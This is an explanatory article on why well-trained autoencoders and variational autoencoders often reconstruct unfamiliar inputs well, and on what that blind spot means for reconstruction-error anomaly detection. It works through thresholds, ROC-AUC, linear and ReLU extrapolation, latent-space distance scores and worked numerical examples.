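# Why well-trained variational autoencoders reconstruct unseen inputs well, and what this means for anomaly detection

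## How an autoencoder is used to detect anomalies

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) traces the idea to work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. One of its main uses is anomaly detection, which means finding inputs that differ from what a user expects, such as an intrusion in a computer network or a defect in a manufactured part. Anomalies are rare and often unlike one another, so engineers seldom have enough examples to train on. Instead, they train the autoencoder only on normal data and flag any later input that it rebuilds badly.

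A well-trained autoencoder, including the probabilistic kind called a variational autoencoder (VAE), often reconstructs unfamiliar inputs as accurately as familiar ones. This is a known weakness of the method, which misses anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs this well.

### Encoder, decoder and latent space

The network has two halves. The encoder turns an input $x$ of $n$ numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or sensor readings) into a code $z$ of $d$ numbers, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the original size. The set of all possible codes is the latent space, and $d$ is the latent dimension. Training adjusts both halves together to make the reconstruction error small on average. The usual measure of that error is the mean squared error (MSE):

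$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

With a code as long as the input, the network could simply copy its input, so designers usually make $d$ much smaller than $n$. Michelucci shows the effect of this bottleneck on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. Codes of 16 numbers gave imperfect but mostly legible digits, and codes of 64 numbers gave clearly better ones. With only 8 numbers, some digits turned into others, such as a 4 into a 9 and a 2 into something like a 3. This is a defect in compression, but it is roughly the behaviour one wants in anomaly detection, where the decoder should respond to an unfamiliar input by producing something it has learned instead of the input.

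### The variational autoencoder

The VAE comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, normally a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent dimension. Its decoder outputs a distribution over inputs. The designer also fixes a prior $p(z)$, a distribution that the codes should resemble, and almost always picks the standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Training then maximises the following quantity, written here with the weight β as in Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*:

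$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's. The first term is the expected log-likelihood of the input given the code. To estimate it, one draws a code from $q(z|x)$, runs the decoder, and takes the log of the probability that the decoder's output assigns to the original input. This term is large when reconstructions are accurate. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. With β = 1, this is the objective of Kingma and Welling, and it is a lower bound on the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the input.

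For a diagonal Gaussian, one whose dimensions vary independently, the KL term has an exact formula:

$$D_{KL} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(1+\log\sigma_j^2-\mu_j^2-\sigma_j^2\right)$$

A dimension with $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$ for every input adds nothing to the KL divergence, but it carries no information about the input. A dimension with $\mu_j=1$ and $\sigma_j=0.5$ adds about 0.82. To encode information about the input, the encoder has to move the means away from zero or narrow the spreads. Both increase the KL divergence, which β weights in the loss. A higher β constrains the latent space more and usually makes reconstructions less faithful.

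During training, the decoder receives a random draw from the encoder's distribution, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The same image therefore reaches the decoder as a slightly different code on every pass, and the loss stays low only if all of those codes decode to nearly the same picture. The KL term keeps each image's distribution of codes wide and close to the origin, so the distributions of different images overlap. A code in the overlap could have come from either image, but the decoder produces only one output for it. Burgess and colleagues point out that the loss is lowest when similar images are next to each other, because confusing them then adds little reconstruction error.

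The latent space is not smooth everywhere when the KL penalty is weak. Burgess and colleagues trained a VAE with the penalty's weight, β, set to 1 on images of a single blob in different positions. Small steps through the latent space mostly shifted the blob slightly, but at some boundaries the blob jumped or a second one appeared. With β = 150, the images changed smoothly throughout.

The link between this probabilistic objective and plain squared error takes one line of algebra, which Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) give in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*. Suppose the decoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $\hat{x}$ and the same fixed variance $s^2$ for every pixel. Then

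$$-\log p(x|z) = \frac{n}{2s^2}\,\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + n\log\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

The last term is a constant, so for any given code, an input is less likely exactly when its squared error is larger. VAE detectors can therefore use the same score as ordinary autoencoders. Dividing the training objective by β also shows that changing β has the same effect as changing the decoder's variance. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) finds that weight β with variance $C$ gives the same gradients, up to a constant factor, as a plain VAE with variance $\beta C$. Rybkin and colleagues add that common software averages the two terms over their dimensions instead of summing them as the theory requires, which also changes the balance between them. A β of 10 may therefore be a much tighter constraint in one paper than in another.

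### From reconstruction to alarm

An engineer first trains the autoencoder on normal data. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), which describes an attack detector for industrial equipment, used 1,130,950 normal observations for training and another 242,346 to monitor reconstruction during training. After training, the engineer freezes the network, feeds it each new input, and records the reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

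Classifying an example as normal or anomalous requires a threshold for its reconstruction error. The threshold should come from normal examples held out of training, because the network has adapted to its training examples and their errors are likely to be too low. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026), a detector for attacks on a car's internal network, split each vehicle's normal traffic into separate sets for training, validation and threshold calibration. The same procedure gave a threshold of 68 for a Sonata and 49 for a Spark, so each trained model needs its own threshold.

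A common rule is to take a high quantile of the held-out scores. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) set the threshold so that one normal window in a thousand would exceed it, which for readings every ten seconds means about one false alarm every three hours. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a stricter version. With $m$ held-out normal scores $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and a new score $S$, they compute

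$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+\#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{1+m}$$

and flag the input when $\hat{p}\le\alpha$. A normal input then triggers a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. The condition is exchangeability: roughly, the new normal input and the held-out ones must be statistically interchangeable, which fails when the data drift over time. The smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is $1/(m+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 held-out examples.

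The guarantee on false alarms holds for any scoring rule, even one that assigns random numbers. But the share of anomalies that the detector catches depends entirely on whether their reconstruction errors are higher than those of normal inputs.

For example, suppose each input is four numbers between 0 and 1, and 19 held-out normal inputs have reconstruction errors from 0.002 to 0.012. At $\alpha = 0.05$, an alarm requires $\hat{p}\le 1/20$, so the new input's error must be above 0.012, the largest of the 19.

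| New input | Reconstruction | MSE | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.005 | no |
| Anomaly A: 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.065 | yes |
| Anomaly B: 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.0025 | no |

Anomaly B has half the error of the normal input. No threshold can catch it without also flagging the normal one.

### Measuring a detector

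Researchers usually compare detectors with measures that need no threshold. The most common is ROC-AUC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. For example, a test set might contain anomalies A and B and three normal inputs with errors of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.010. A's error is higher than all three and B's is lower than all three, so the anomaly has the higher error in three of the six pairs and the ROC-AUC is 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal inputs.

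Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve. To compute it, one ranks the inputs from highest score to lowest, records at each anomaly the share of inputs so far that are anomalies, and averages those shares. In the example, anomaly A ranks first (1 out of 1) and anomaly B last (2 out of 5), so the average precision is 0.7. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) explains that ROC-AUC keeps its meaning whatever the mix of normal and anomalous inputs, while the area under the precision-recall curve depends on that mix. In simulations with random scores, *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that this area roughly equals the share of anomalies in the test set. ROC-AUC stayed near 0.5 on average, but a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance when one class had very few examples.

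ROC-AUC and average precision can give very different impressions of the same detector. *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (An and Cho, 2015) tested a VAE on network traffic containing 520 records of a rare attack. The VAE had a ROC-AUC of 0.921 but an average precision of 0.0096. Based on the paper's description of the data split, the test set held close to a million normal records, so random scores would have had an average precision of about 0.0005. The VAE did much better than chance, but an analyst working down its list of alarms would still have found that almost all of them were false.

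Work on images often reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how good a reconstruction is and is not itself a measure of detection:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and PSNR is measured in decibels. A higher PSNR means a more accurate reconstruction, and a tenfold rise in squared error lowers the PSNR by 10 decibels. In the table, the normal input has a PSNR of 23.0, anomaly A has 11.9 and anomaly B has 26.0.

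### Reconstruction probability

An and Cho proposed one of the early VAE detectors, which replaced the squared error with a score called the reconstruction probability. For each input, their method draws several codes from the encoder's distribution. For each code, the decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every feature, and the method calculates how probable the original input is under them. The reconstruction probability is the average over the draws, and a low value marks an anomaly. It estimates the first term of the VAE objective.

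Reconstruction probability differs from squared error because it uses the decoder's variance for each feature. An error of 0.2 on a feature with a decoder standard deviation of 0.1 adds 2 to the negative log-probability through the squared-error term, while the same error on a feature with a standard deviation of 0.4 adds only 0.125. Features that are hard to predict even in normal data therefore raise fewer false alarms. An and Cho argued that a probability gives an objective threshold because 1% means the same thing for any data. That claim is too strong for continuous features, where the decoder gives a probability density whose value changes with the unit of measurement. The threshold still has to be calibrated on held-out normal data.

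Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) still use this score in *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets*, but they add the KL term to it so that an input that decodes well, but only from an unusual part of the latent space, also scores high. They trained on unlabelled synthetic travel data in which they had planted anomalies. A VAE with extra terms for each traveller found 48% of the anomalies, compared with 30% without those terms and 29% for the Mahalanobis distance, a much older statistic that measures how far a point lies from the average after allowing for correlations.

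An and Cho also ran ten experiments on MNIST, each time leaving one digit out of training and treating it as the anomaly. The VAE's ROC-AUC was 0.921 for the digit 2 and 0.917 for 0, but 0.596 for 7, 0.545 for 9 and only 0.136 for 1. This means the VAE scored a randomly chosen 1 as more normal than a randomly chosen normal digit about 86% of the time. An ordinary autoencoder scored by squared error did no better on 1, at 0.135. From the reconstructions, An and Cho inferred that the VAE had learned vertical strokes from other digits, such as the one in the middle of a 4 or on the right of a 7 or 9.

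### The assumption and two kinds of generalisation

All of these detectors assume that the network reconstructs normal inputs better than anomalies. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, describe the ideal case, in which every anomaly scores higher than every normal input. Training does not optimize for this separation, because the loss is an average over normal examples only. Two networks with the same loss on normal data can therefore differ on an anomaly, with one reconstructing it well and the other poorly.

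Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) argue geometrically in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* that training constrains the model on normal samples but does not limit its output elsewhere. If all normal data lie on two lines crossing at the origin, a linear autoencoder that reconstructs both lines perfectly must also reconstruct every sum of a point on one and a point on the other. These sums fill the plane containing the lines, so every anomaly in that plane gets an error of zero. If the latent dimension is reduced to one, the network can no longer reconstruct both lines, and valid normal inputs get high errors. A nonlinear network could in principle reconstruct only the two lines, but training it to have low error on them is not enough to ensure this. Anomalies far from the training data can also get low errors, as Bouman and Heskes prove for linear autoencoders.

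*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) notes that low reconstruction error on normal examples is not generally enough for finding anomalies, and *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) says that autoencoders may generalise too well.

A detector has to generalise to new normal inputs, because if it rebuilt only its training examples, every new normal input would be flagged as an anomaly. VAEs are good at this. Kingma and Welling found that surplus latent dimensions did not cause overfitting, which they credited to the regularising effect of the objective. But a detector fails if it also generalises to anomalies, and the two kinds of generalisation are hard to separate. For example, the vertical stroke that helps a network rebuild a new 4 also lets it rebuild an anomalous 1. Muñoz and colleagues describe a similar trade-off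 in choosing the latent dimension, which should be large enough to capture the main dependencies in the data but small enough that the model does not rebuild every observation well. Held-out normal data can show when the latent dimension is too small but not when it is too large, because a network that rebuilds everything also rebuilds normal data. Engineers can detect that problem only by testing the network on anomalies.

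## Points far from the training data that are reconstructed almost perfectly

An autoencoder can have zero reconstruction error on an input that is arbitrarily far from its training data. Bouman and Heskes call this out-of-bounds reconstruction. In the worst case they describe, an anomaly far from every training example has an error no higher than the lowest error in the training set, so no threshold can separate it from the normal data. They prove that such points exist for linear autoencoders and search for them in nonlinear ones.

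### Principal component analysis and the linear autoencoder

The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), a much older way to compress data. PCA finds the $d$ perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most, and replaces each input with its projection onto the subspace that these directions span. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be these directions, each of length 1, and subtract the training mean from every input. The code for $x$ is then $V^\top x$, and the reconstruction is

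$$\hat{x} = VV^\top x$$

Now take any list $c$ of $d$ numbers and let $a = Vc$, which is a point in the subspace. Since the columns of $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1, $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, and

$$\hat{a} = VV^\top Vc = Vc = a$$

The reconstruction error is exactly zero, and the point $a$ can be arbitrarily far from the training data because it is as long as $c$. If every training point is within $R$ of the mean and $c$ is longer than $R+\delta$, then $a$ is more than $\delta$ away from every training point.

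For example, suppose two thermometers hang in the same room. In normal operation they agree almost perfectly and read between 15 and 25 degrees, so the data lie along the line in direction (1,1). With one latent dimension, PCA replaces both readings with their average.

| Readings | Reconstruction | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: (20.1, 19.9) | (20, 20) | 0.01 |
| Thermometers disagree: (21, 19) | (20, 20) | 1 |
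| Both very hot: (100, 100) | (100, 100) | 0 |

The detector flags a two-degree disagreement between the thermometers, but it rates a room at 100 degrees as less anomalous than a room at a normal temperature. Bouman and Heskes point out that an attacker who knows about such a region of inputs could use it to avoid detection.

A linear autoencoder can also reconstruct points far from the training data almost perfectly, because it learns the same projection as PCA. Its encoder and decoder each multiply by a matrix, and Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that when training reaches the lowest possible error, the two matrices together perform the PCA projection. The encoder may rotate or stretch the code, but the decoder undoes this. Constant terms in the layers only replace the separate step of subtracting the mean, and extra linear layers change nothing because a product of matrices is another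 matrix.

### Several kinds of normal data

Normal data often come in several kinds, and a linear autoencoder then has a second blind spot. The earlier example of two crossing lines is one case of a general result that Yamaç and colleagues prove: if the possible outputs of a linear autoencoder include several normal subspaces, they must also include the whole span of those subspaces, which is the set of all sums of their points. If the map $P$ reconstructs a point $u_1$ from one subspace and $u_2$ from another exactly, then linearity gives

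$$P(u_1+u_2) = Pu_1 + Pu_2 = u_1+u_2$$

These sums can lie close to the normal data, but the span can also be much larger than it. For example, ten kinds of input that each vary in three directions of their own can span 30 dimensions, and a linear autoencoder that reconstructs all ten kinds also reconstructs any blend of them.

Yamaç and colleagues tested this on toy data with two normal subspaces. A linear autoencoder with two latent dimensions had an average error of 0.143 on new normal points and 0.136 on anomalies, with a ROC-AUC of 0.456. Cutting the latent space to one dimension raised both errors to about 1.4 and gave a ROC-AUC of 0.422. A nonlinear autoencoder with two latent dimensions had errors of 0.244 on normal points and 1.624 on anomalies, and separated the two groups perfectly. So a nonlinear network can avoid this problem, at least in a small example. Their remedy, called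 push and pull, penalizes the network for reproducing altered copies of normal inputs.

### The linear variational autoencoder

A VAE adds noise to its codes, and its training loss includes a KL penalty for codes that are far from the origin. For a linear VAE, we can work out exactly whether these help it handle distant points better. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best possible linear VAE is the same model as probabilistic PCA. This model draws a code from a standard Gaussian, applies a linear map $W$, adds the data mean $\mu$, and then adds Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ in every direction.

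Let $u_j$ be the principal directions that the model keeps and $\lambda_j$ the total variance of the data along each of them. At the optimum, column $j$ of $W$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_j - s^2}\,u_j$, and the encoder's mean for latent dimension $j$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_j-s^2}\;u_j^\top(x-\mu)/\lambda_j$. Decoding this mean multiplies by $\sqrt{\lambda_j-s^2}$ a second time, which gives

$$\hat{x}-\mu = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(1-\frac{s^2}{\lambda_j}\right)u_j u_j^\top (x-\mu)$$

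Apart from the factor in brackets, this is PCA. The VAE pulls each coordinate towards the mean by a fraction equal to the noise variance divided by the total variance. That fraction is tiny along directions in which the data vary widely.

Suppose there are ten inputs and one latent dimension, with a variance of 100 along the main axis and noise of variance 1 in every direction. The factor is 0.99, so a point at 50 on the main axis, five standard deviations from the mean, is reconstructed at 49.5, with a squared error of 0.25 summed over the ten inputs. A typical normal point has a squared error of about 9, because the code holds no information about the other nine directions and each contributes a noise variance of 1. The distant point has a much lower error even though normal data are about 270,000 times less dense there than at their centre. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly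 detection* describes the opposite as ideal, with error rising as the density of the training data falls. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, a point on the main axis is not flagged until it is about 465 from the mean, or more than 46 standard deviations.

A real anomaly would probably not lie exactly on the axis. If it has the usual noise in the other nine directions, its squared error is about 9.25, and the ROC-AUC for such anomalies is about 0.52, which is close to chance.

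The reconstruction probability that An and Cho proposed does not help in this example, because the decoder's variance is the same for every input and feature. The KL term helps because it is about 14.2 for the point at 50 but averages 2.3 for normal points. It is larger for the distant point because the encoder has to place that point's code almost five units from the origin. A score that includes the KL term, like that of Muñoz and colleagues, would therefore be much higher for the distant point than its reconstruction error alone.

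A larger β acts like a larger noise variance, so β = 10 lowers the factor from 0.99 to 0.9. The point at 50 is then reconstructed as 45, with a squared error of 25, just above the 1% threshold of about 23. At β = 100 the factor reaches zero and the latent dimension carries no information, an example of posterior collapse. The model then outputs the mean for every input, so distant points have very large errors, but normal points also have an average squared error of 109.

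### Why nonlinear networks extrapolate in straight lines

Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay switched on, the whole network is a linear map plus a constant. A network has finitely many units, so on a straight path away from the data there is a last point at which any unit switches. The linear map and constant stay the same beyond that point, however far the path continues. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the behaviour of ReLU networks far from their training data to these unbounded outer regions.

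The last switch could in principle be very far out, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this usually makes little difference, because networks become almost linear just outside the training range. They fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions outside that range, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the predictions of infinitely wide two-layer networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. Their experiments covered other depths and widths.

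Linear behaviour alone does not make the reconstruction accurate. Start at a point $x_0$ beyond the last switch and move a distance $h$ in direction $v$. The output then changes by $hb$ for some fixed vector $b$, and the error is

$$x-\hat{x} = (x_0-\hat{x}_0) + h\,(v-b)$$

If $b$ equals $v$, the error never grows. Otherwise it eventually grows, at a rate that depends on the difference between $b$ and $v$. Training makes this difference small along directions in which the normal data are spread out, because the linear piece at the edge of the data also has to reconstruct the outermost normal points.

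In the thermometer example, a simple ReLU autoencoder could compute the code $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and output half of it for each reading. This reconstructs all normal data exactly, and also (100, 100). At (−100, −100), the unit switches off, the output is (0, 0), and the MSE is 10,000. Reconstruction error would therefore flag (−100, −100) but not (100, 100). If training left a mismatch of 1%, each output at (100, 100), which is 75 degrees beyond the hottest normal reading, would be wrong by about 0.75 degrees. The MSE would be about 0.56, still lower than for readings of 21 and 19.

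Bouman and Heskes saw this pattern in small networks with one latent dimension. They trained one on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and mapped the error over the surrounding plane. An area well outside the data had an MSE below 0.1, which was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. When the data followed the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ with some noise, the areas of low error also continued outwards in straight lines, even though the curve bends. The same happened with a larger network that had 100 units in its widest layers.

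The reconstruction task itself may make this worse, because copying the input is a linear function. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate badly on most functions but well on linear ones, provided that the training data cover all directions. Their networks had no bottleneck, however, so the result is only weak evidence about autoencoders.

Sigmoid units behave differently because their outputs stay between 0 and 1. A decoder whose last hidden layer consists of sigmoids can therefore only produce outputs within some distance $R$ of the origin. An input at distance $D$ must differ from its reconstruction by at least $D-R$, so very distant points always have large errors. In Bouman and Heskes's experiments, the low-error area of a sigmoid autoencoder ended about where the data ended. They add that sigmoids make deep networks hard to train.

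Bouman and Heskes sort activation functions by smoothness and say that smooth ones like the sigmoid generally suit anomaly detection better than those with a kink like the ReLU. The property that matters is probably boundedness. The GELU, a common smooth alternative to the ReLU, also grows without limit for large positive inputs. *Exactness at Inference* reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged on both sides of its training range, even though a single GELU unit goes to zero for large negative inputs.

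Pixel values are bounded, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. If they run from 0 to 1, two images of 784 pixels can be at most 28 apart in Euclidean distance. Image decoders also commonly end in a sigmoid, which keeps their output in the same range. Out-of-bounds reconstruction of images therefore concerns images that look unlike the training data, rather than points enormously far from it.

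### The gap between two clusters

An autoencoder can also reconstruct points between groups of normal data. With PCA, this happens because the line through two clusters includes everything between them. One can show that a nonlinear network with one latent dimension can also reconstruct some point in the gap with exactly zero error.

Suppose the codes of the two clusters lie around −1 and 1. Let $g(z)$ be the code obtained by decoding $z$ and encoding the result, and suppose this round trip pulls codes towards the nearer cluster, so that $g(-0.5)=-0.8$ and $g(0.5)=0.8$. Then $g(z)-z$ is −0.3 at $z=-0.5$ and +0.3 at $z=0.5$. Because the network is continuous, this difference must be zero at some code $z^*$ in between. The encoder maps the point decoded from $z^*$ back to $z^*$, so the autoencoder reconstructs that point perfectly. The point belongs to neither cluster, because its code is outside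 the range of both. Pulling inputs towards familiar examples is desirable in a detector, but it also guarantees that there is a point between the clusters that reconstruction error cannot flag.

Bouman and Heskes found low reconstruction errors between two Gaussian clusters with both ReLU and sigmoid units. In the sigmoid network, a band of low error crossed the gap where the sigmoids for the two clusters overlapped. A substantial part of this band had a lower error than many normal points, though no point in it had a lower error than all of them.

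Continuity can also cause false alarms. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) studies normal data on a circle. If the autoencoder has one latent dimension, its continuous encoder must give some pair of opposite points the same code, and therefore the same reconstruction. On a circle of radius 1, these points are 2 apart, so at least one of them is at least 1 away from its reconstruction, although both are normal. A second latent dimension removes this problem, but if the inputs are points in a plane, two latent dimensions are enough to copy any input, including one at the empty centre of the circle.

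### Constructed digits and real ones

To test this on images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. It had ReLU units, a sigmoid output and only two latent dimensions, too few for it to simply copy its input. They decoded each point of a grid over the latent space into an image and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed that image. Near the latent point (−4.2, −5.2), they found an area of very low error outside the bounds of the training data. The image from this area has some features of the training digits but does not look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47.

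A second network, trained on the digits 0 and 1, had a small area of low error where the two classes met. An image from this area mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on the training data was 1.61. These errors cannot be averages per pixel, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the training minimum is above 1. The ratios of about 600 and 70 do not depend on the scale.

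These ratios exaggerate the problem because the decoder made the anomalies. The autoencoder reconstructs a decoded image perfectly whenever the encoder recovers the code that produced it. A real handwritten 4 has details that a two-number code cannot hold, and these probably account for most of its error. A fairer test would compare the constructed anomalies with images decoded from the codes of real 4s, 5s and 7s, which may also have very low errors. The experiment proves that the blind spots exist, but it does not show how often real anomalies fall into them.

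For real digits, Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the network for 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits. The reconstruction error was informative overall, with a ROC-AUC of 0.866, but detection varied widely between digits. In a two-stage version with more latent dimensions, the image error flagged 97% of the 2s and 95% of the 0s but only 12% of the 1s and 10% of the 9s. False-alarm rates for the normal digits (4, 5 and 7) were between 2% and 5%.

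Other experiments also found low reconstruction errors on real images. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained an autoencoder only on zeros. It reconstructed several images of other digits better than at least 48% of new zeros. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained one on all the MNIST digits. It reconstructed characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in many alphabets, as well as fragments of digits. It failed on a picture of a shirt, so it had not learned to copy every input. Their normalised autoencoder is meant to prevent good reconstructions of unfamiliar inputs by raising the error on inputs that the model itself generates.

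None of the networks that Bouman and Heskes tested was a VAE. Yoon and colleagues write that VAEs also reconstruct outliers, for reasons that were still unclear in 2021. The linear VAE suggests one possible reason, but a deep VAE is not linear, and the noise added to its codes during training may change how it reconstructs points far from the training data.

The blind spots were also unstable. Bouman and Heskes found them with only some random seeds and choices of digits, and within a single training run an area could disappear after one pass through the data and return after the next. They recommend searching each trained network for low-error points, using a grid for two latent dimensions and gradient-based optimisation for more. Someone then has to check the results, because not every low-error area is a fault. One area in the network for the digits 0 and 1 held few training examples but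 decoded to a slanted 1, an unusual but normal digit.

### Measuring distance in the latent space

The point (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but its code is very unusual. Denouden and colleagues therefore add a second measurement, the Mahalanobis distance between an input's code $z$ and the average training code $\bar{z}$:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\bar{z})^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar{z})}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training codes, so the distance is in standard deviations. They divide this distance and the reconstruction error each by its own standard deviation on held-out normal data, then add the results. In the linear VAE example, the point at 50 has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, which only about one normal point in two million would exceed.

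In a test on MNIST, a separate autoencoder was trained on each digit, and the other nine digits were treated as anomalies. The latent dimension for each digit was the one at which plain reconstruction error performed best. The combined score still had a higher ROC-AUC than plain reconstruction error for eight of the ten digits. With 3 as the normal digit, the ROC-AUC was 0.912 instead of 0.861, and with 8 it was 0.836 instead of 0.778. The combined score did slightly worse for 1 (0.998 instead of 0.999) and much worse for 5 (0.802 instead of 0.920).

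The combined score was also less sensitive to an overly large latent space. With 2 as the normal digit, raising the latent dimension from 4 to 64 lowered the ROC-AUC of reconstruction error from 0.900 to 0.696, while the combined score's rose from 0.918 to 0.937. With 798 dimensions, more than the number of pixels, both did badly, with reconstruction error at 0.652 and the combined score at 0.599.

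Bouman and Heskes object that distances and densities in the latent space do not always reveal anomalies, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data. For example, if two equally large clusters have codes around −1 and 1, the average code is 0, in the middle of the gap. An anomaly with this code has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, lower than that of almost any normal point. It may also have no reconstruction error, in which case adding the two scores does not help. VAEs may be especially prone to this, because the KL term draws the codes of different classes together and leaves little empty space between them.

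Measuring the distance to the nearest training code, instead of the average one, avoids part of the problem. Let $x_i$ be a training example with code $z_i$, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch the distance between two codes. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x-x_i\| \le \|x-\hat{x}\| + L\,\|z-z_i\| + \|\hat{x}_i-x_i\|$$

If all three terms on the right are small, the input is close to a training example. A distant point can therefore have both a low reconstruction error and a code near that of a well-reconstructed training example only if the decoder is very steep. But $L$ can be large in a deep network, and an anomaly such as a hairline crack may be close to a normal image. Denouden and colleagues chose the average code partly because comparing every new input with the whole training set takes a lot of time and memory.

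*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) applies this local approach to a powered ankle brace that has to recognise unfamiliar movements. Reconstruction error worked poorly, probably because the unfamiliar data included a lot of standing still, which is easy to reconstruct. The developers instead compared the density of training codes around a new code with the density around its neighbours.

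Another way to detect anomalies is to measure distances between the inputs directly, without an autoencoder. *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* (Bouman, 2025) compares many detectors on real-world data and recommends two older methods that can find the most common types of anomaly. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, scores an input by its distance to the closest training examples, so it would flag two thermometers reading 100 degrees. It is less useful on raw images, because moving a digit a few pixels to the side can change more pixel values than replacing it with a different digit.

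## A street-scene autoencoder that reconstructs scenes it was not trained on

VAEs built to compress photographs can reconstruct many images unlike any in their training data. In *Conditioning Latent-Space Clusters for Real-World Anomaly Classification*, Bogdoll, Pavlitska and colleagues (2023) write that "a well-trained VAE will reconstruct unseen anomalies," and their own detector looks for anomalies in the latent space instead. Their evidence for the claim is an earlier study, *Compressing Sensor Data for Remote Assistance of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bogdoll, Jestram and colleagues, 2021), which is about compression rather than anomaly detection. A self-driving car that gets stuck may need help from a person who sees through its cameras, but raw video would overload the mobile network. The study therefore compared several codecs (programs that compress and restore data), including a VAE.

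### The compression study

The VAE follows a 2018 design by Ballé and colleagues. The encoder's output is rounded to whole numbers, and another part of the network estimates how probable each number is, so that common values take few bits to store and rare ones take many. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda R$$

where $R$ is the bit-rate in bits per pixel and $\lambda$ sets the price of a bit.

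This is the VAE objective in another form, with $\lambda$ in the role of β. Training adds uniform noise of width 1 to the code in place of rounding. The density $q(z|x)$ is then 1 wherever it is not zero, so its logarithm is 0 and the KL divergence reduces to the average of $-\log p(z)$. With logarithms to base 2, that is the number of bits needed to store the code. Unlike the fixed prior of a standard VAE, $p(z)$ is learned during training and adapts to each image, so a complicated picture can have a longer code than a simple one.

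Bogdoll and colleagues trained the VAE for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 7,481 images from KITTI, a collection of daytime street scenes. Each training example was a random crop of 256 by 256 pixels, about 14% of a full image. At one crop per image per epoch, training used roughly 750,000 crops.

They then gave the VAE two pictures from outside KITTI, one of a street at night and one of a street with an object that does not belong there. They judged both reconstructions to be good. A second codec, based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), also did well, while the older JPEG2000 format distorted the colours and broke the picture into large fragments.

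Two scenes judged by eye, at a bit-rate low enough to make JPEG2000 images look bad, are thin evidence for a general claim about anomalies. The study gives no reconstruction errors for these two scenes, so we can't compare them with ordinary KITTI images to find out whether a detector would have missed them.

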